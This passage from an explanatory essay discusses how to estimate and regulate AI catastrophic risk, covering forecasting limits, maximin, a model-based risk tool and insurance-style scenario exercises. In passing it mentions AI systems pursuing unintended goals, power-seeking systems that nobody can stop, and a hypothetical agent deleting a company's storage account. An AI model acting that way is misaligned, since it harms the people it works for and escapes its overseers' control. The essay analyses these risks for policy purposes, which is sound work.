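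One reason may be that the available evidence doesn't distinguish between the theories. If one theory predicts a catastrophe in 2050 and another predicts none, but both predict an uneventful 2026, then an uneventful 2026 doesn't change their relative odds.

Track records don't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts from each to show reliably that the first is better by the logarithmic score, and about a trillion by the Brier score. The numbers are this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough by the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So researchers could detect a habit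 of overestimating rare events in general. But nobody can ever score a forecast of extinction, and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to it.

Their deeper objection is about legitimacy, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a probability estimate with no method behind it doesn't provide one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

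A common reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. If the chance of minor trouble is 15%, a company that maximises expected value and chooses full release is treating the chance of serious harm as below 11.4%. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents inaction as the neutral choice. But a single choice implies only a range of probabilities, and Ellsberg's bettors show that people can deliberately make a set of choices that no probabilities fit. An implied probability also has no more evidence behind it than a stated one.

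*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model meant to make risk estimates more transparent. It breaks the risk into steps, such as whether people will build advanced systems that seek power and whether anyone will be able to stop them. Users can enter their own estimates or those of expert reviewers. The reviewers' median estimate for a catastrophe was about 9%, but the spread was so wide that the model's developers doubt any expected utility based on a combined figure would be credible. They show the whole spread instead. They also hope that debating specific assumptions will help people agree, as it did in a dispute over old oil platforms off California, where 20 of 22 organisations ended up supporting the same plan.

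In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues that regulators don't have to wait for a precise calculation of the risk, though he accepts that nobody can make one. They have acted on rough estimates before, in areas such as climate change and pandemics. He also thinks history offers some guidance about parts of the event, if not the whole. For example, AI systems already pursue unintended goals, and more capable species have often driven others to extinction. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

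Maximin is a weaker basis for Tokson's conclusion than it seems. He applies it only when the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", and deciding that requires at least a rough probability. The rule is also much stricter than the policy he supports. In the release table, it would block the release altogether, whereas he praises a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. And maximin might not recommend a ban if the ban could itself lead to a catastrophe, say by leaving the most advanced AI to a reckless government.

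Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar difficulty. They say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but as a reader of their essay commented, someone who thinks such risks are too uncertain to estimate can hardly be confident about that. The reader also asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but need not help if it is high.

The disagreement matters more for some policies than for others. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is cheap and easy to reverse, so it can be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. Halting AI development would be extremely expensive, so whether it is justified depends heavily on which figure is closer to the truth.

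### Scenarios and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to produce estimates for AI catastrophes that nobody has seen. They think the main obstacle is that analysts haven't imagined many of the possible harms, and so can't give them a probability. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined yet. They aim to keep moving events out of the last group.

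Their model is an exercise that the US government already requires insurers to carry out. In one recent version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and each insurer has to estimate what it would pay out.

For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios of this kind. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would start again with new scenarios. In the simplest version of the mathematics, catastrophes arrive at random, each with a random amount of damage, and

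expected damage = average number of events per year × average damage per event × number of years

Suppose the file company has never lost its whole storage account. A writer describes how the agent could delete it, and an underwriter estimates that this would happen once in 200 years and cost $50 million. The expected damage is then $250,000 a year, but the company would have estimated zero if it had used only its own records.

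Carpenter and colleagues find that their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than observed events alone, under reasonable assumptions about costs. The process works better when writers and underwriters stay independent, and when the scenarios explain in detail what causes the harm and what might prevent it. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency, since an implausible story should get a low probability once someone has to explain it in detail.

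These findings come from a mathematical model of the process, which can't show that real underwriters would estimate AI risks well. Underwriters would have no more past cases to count than the tournament forecasters did, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the underwriters' numbers too. Even if those numbers aren't useful, the scenarios could serve as stress tests. For example, the file company could run the deleted storage account scenario through its simulator.
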